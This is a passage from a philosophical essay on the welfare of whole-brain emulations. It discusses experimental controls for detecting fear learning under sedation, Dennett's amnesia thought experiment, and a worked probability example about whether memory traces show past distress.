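If plasticity is on, any input changes connections. A burn and a light touch will both leave marks, and so would two different light touches, so a difference between the copies proves very little. The operator needs a third copy that receives another kind of neutral input, to show how much the effects of two harmless experiences differ. A fourth, with plasticity switched off during sedation, would show whether the avoidance depends on changed connections. Swapping the two tunes in another pair of copies would rule out the possibility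 that they avoid one tune only because it is less pleasant. Asis used similar controls, including a run that punished the other odor and produced the mirror image of the original result.

Small differences between the copies can grow, because one extra spike can alter which neurons fire next. If the copies run for a simulated week after the event, they may think, choose and learn different things, until their connections differ in many ways unrelated to the burn. Giving both copies the same sequence of random numbers would help at first, but it wouldn't stop the original difference from spreading. Asis largely avoided the problem by starting each training trial from rest, so that only the changed connections carried over. A human emulation couldn't live normally if the operator reset its activity every few seconds. The operator would need to run many pairs of copies with different random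 noise and look for differences that recur across the pairs.

The operator could then try to find out which of those differences matter, for example by changing only the suspect connections in an unharmed copy to match the harmed copies and seeing whether it begins to avoid the tune. Researchers have done similar experiments in mice, using light to reactivate particular neurons, but an operator could be far more precise.

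*The test itself may cause distress.* The operator gives noxious input to a copy that may be able to feel it, and has to do so many times to get a reliable answer. If the sedation fails, the experiment causes the suffering it was meant to prevent. The later choice between rooms may also frighten the copy.

Sandberg's principle of analogy suggests treating such a test like the corresponding experiment on an animal or a person. Surgeons wouldn't burn sedated patients to see whether they became afraid of a tune. Operators could start with models of very simple animals, use the weakest input that might leave a trace, and stop as soon as the recordings showed activity resembling distress. They could also pair the tune with something pleasant. If a sedated emulation later preferred that tune without remembering it, the operator would know that the sedation hadn't stopped emotional learning, and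 no copy would have been hurt. A negative result would be less informative, because fear learning and reward learning may survive sedation to different degrees. Driving dopamine neurons directly, as Asis did, avoids simulating an injury, but it may be no less unpleasant for an emulation that could feel.

### Distress, later harm and evidence

A trace can matter for welfare in two ways. It may harm the emulation later by making it anxious or making it avoid things for no reason it can identify. It may also be evidence that the emulation was distressed when the trace formed, which would be a separate harm.

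In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined giving surgical patients curare, which paralyzes them, together with a drug that later erases all memory of the operation. The patients would feel everything but have no complaints afterwards. Few people would accept this in place of a real anesthetic, even with a guarantee that they would wake up cheerful and stay that way. People care about what happens to them during the operation as well as what they remember.

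Dennett used examples like this in a broader argument that ordinary beliefs about pain are inconsistent, so nobody could build a computer that satisfies all of them. One can accept his point about amnesia without accepting that conclusion. Forgetting prevents some harms, such as nightmares about the operation and dread of the next one, but an emulated drug that only causes forgetting would not prevent the worst part of the experience, which is the pain during the operation.

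The scale could also be much larger than in a hospital, because a company could copy an emulation cheaply. If a million copies each went through two minutes of distress and then forgot it, the total would be nearly four years of distress, and none of the copies would complain.

A sedated emulation might also learn a fear without feeling distress at the time. This would still be worth preventing, because the fear would affect the emulation once it was awake. Preventing it might require deeper sedation than preventing distress does.

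How far a trace should count as evidence of past distress depends on how often traces form without it. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a sedated emulation was distressed. Suppose also that distress leaves a detectable trace 60% of the time, and that the same input leaves one 20% of the time when there is no distress. If the operator finds a trace, the probability of distress becomes:

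(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

If the operator looks and finds none, it becomes:

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.05

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for patients, let alone emulations. If the real numbers are similar, finding a trace would be a reason for concern but far from proof, and finding none would be only mildly reassuring.

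No trace could form in frozen connections, whether or not the emulation was distressed, so finding none would leave the estimate at 10%. Restoring a saved state would have the same effect, because it would erase every change made since the save without undoing any distress. A developer could truthfully say that an emulation had no memory of a procedure, no change in its behavior and no altered connections, even if it had been terrified throughout. To find out whether it was distressed, someone would have to examine its activity during the procedure and compare it with the activity of an awake emulation that could say how it felt.
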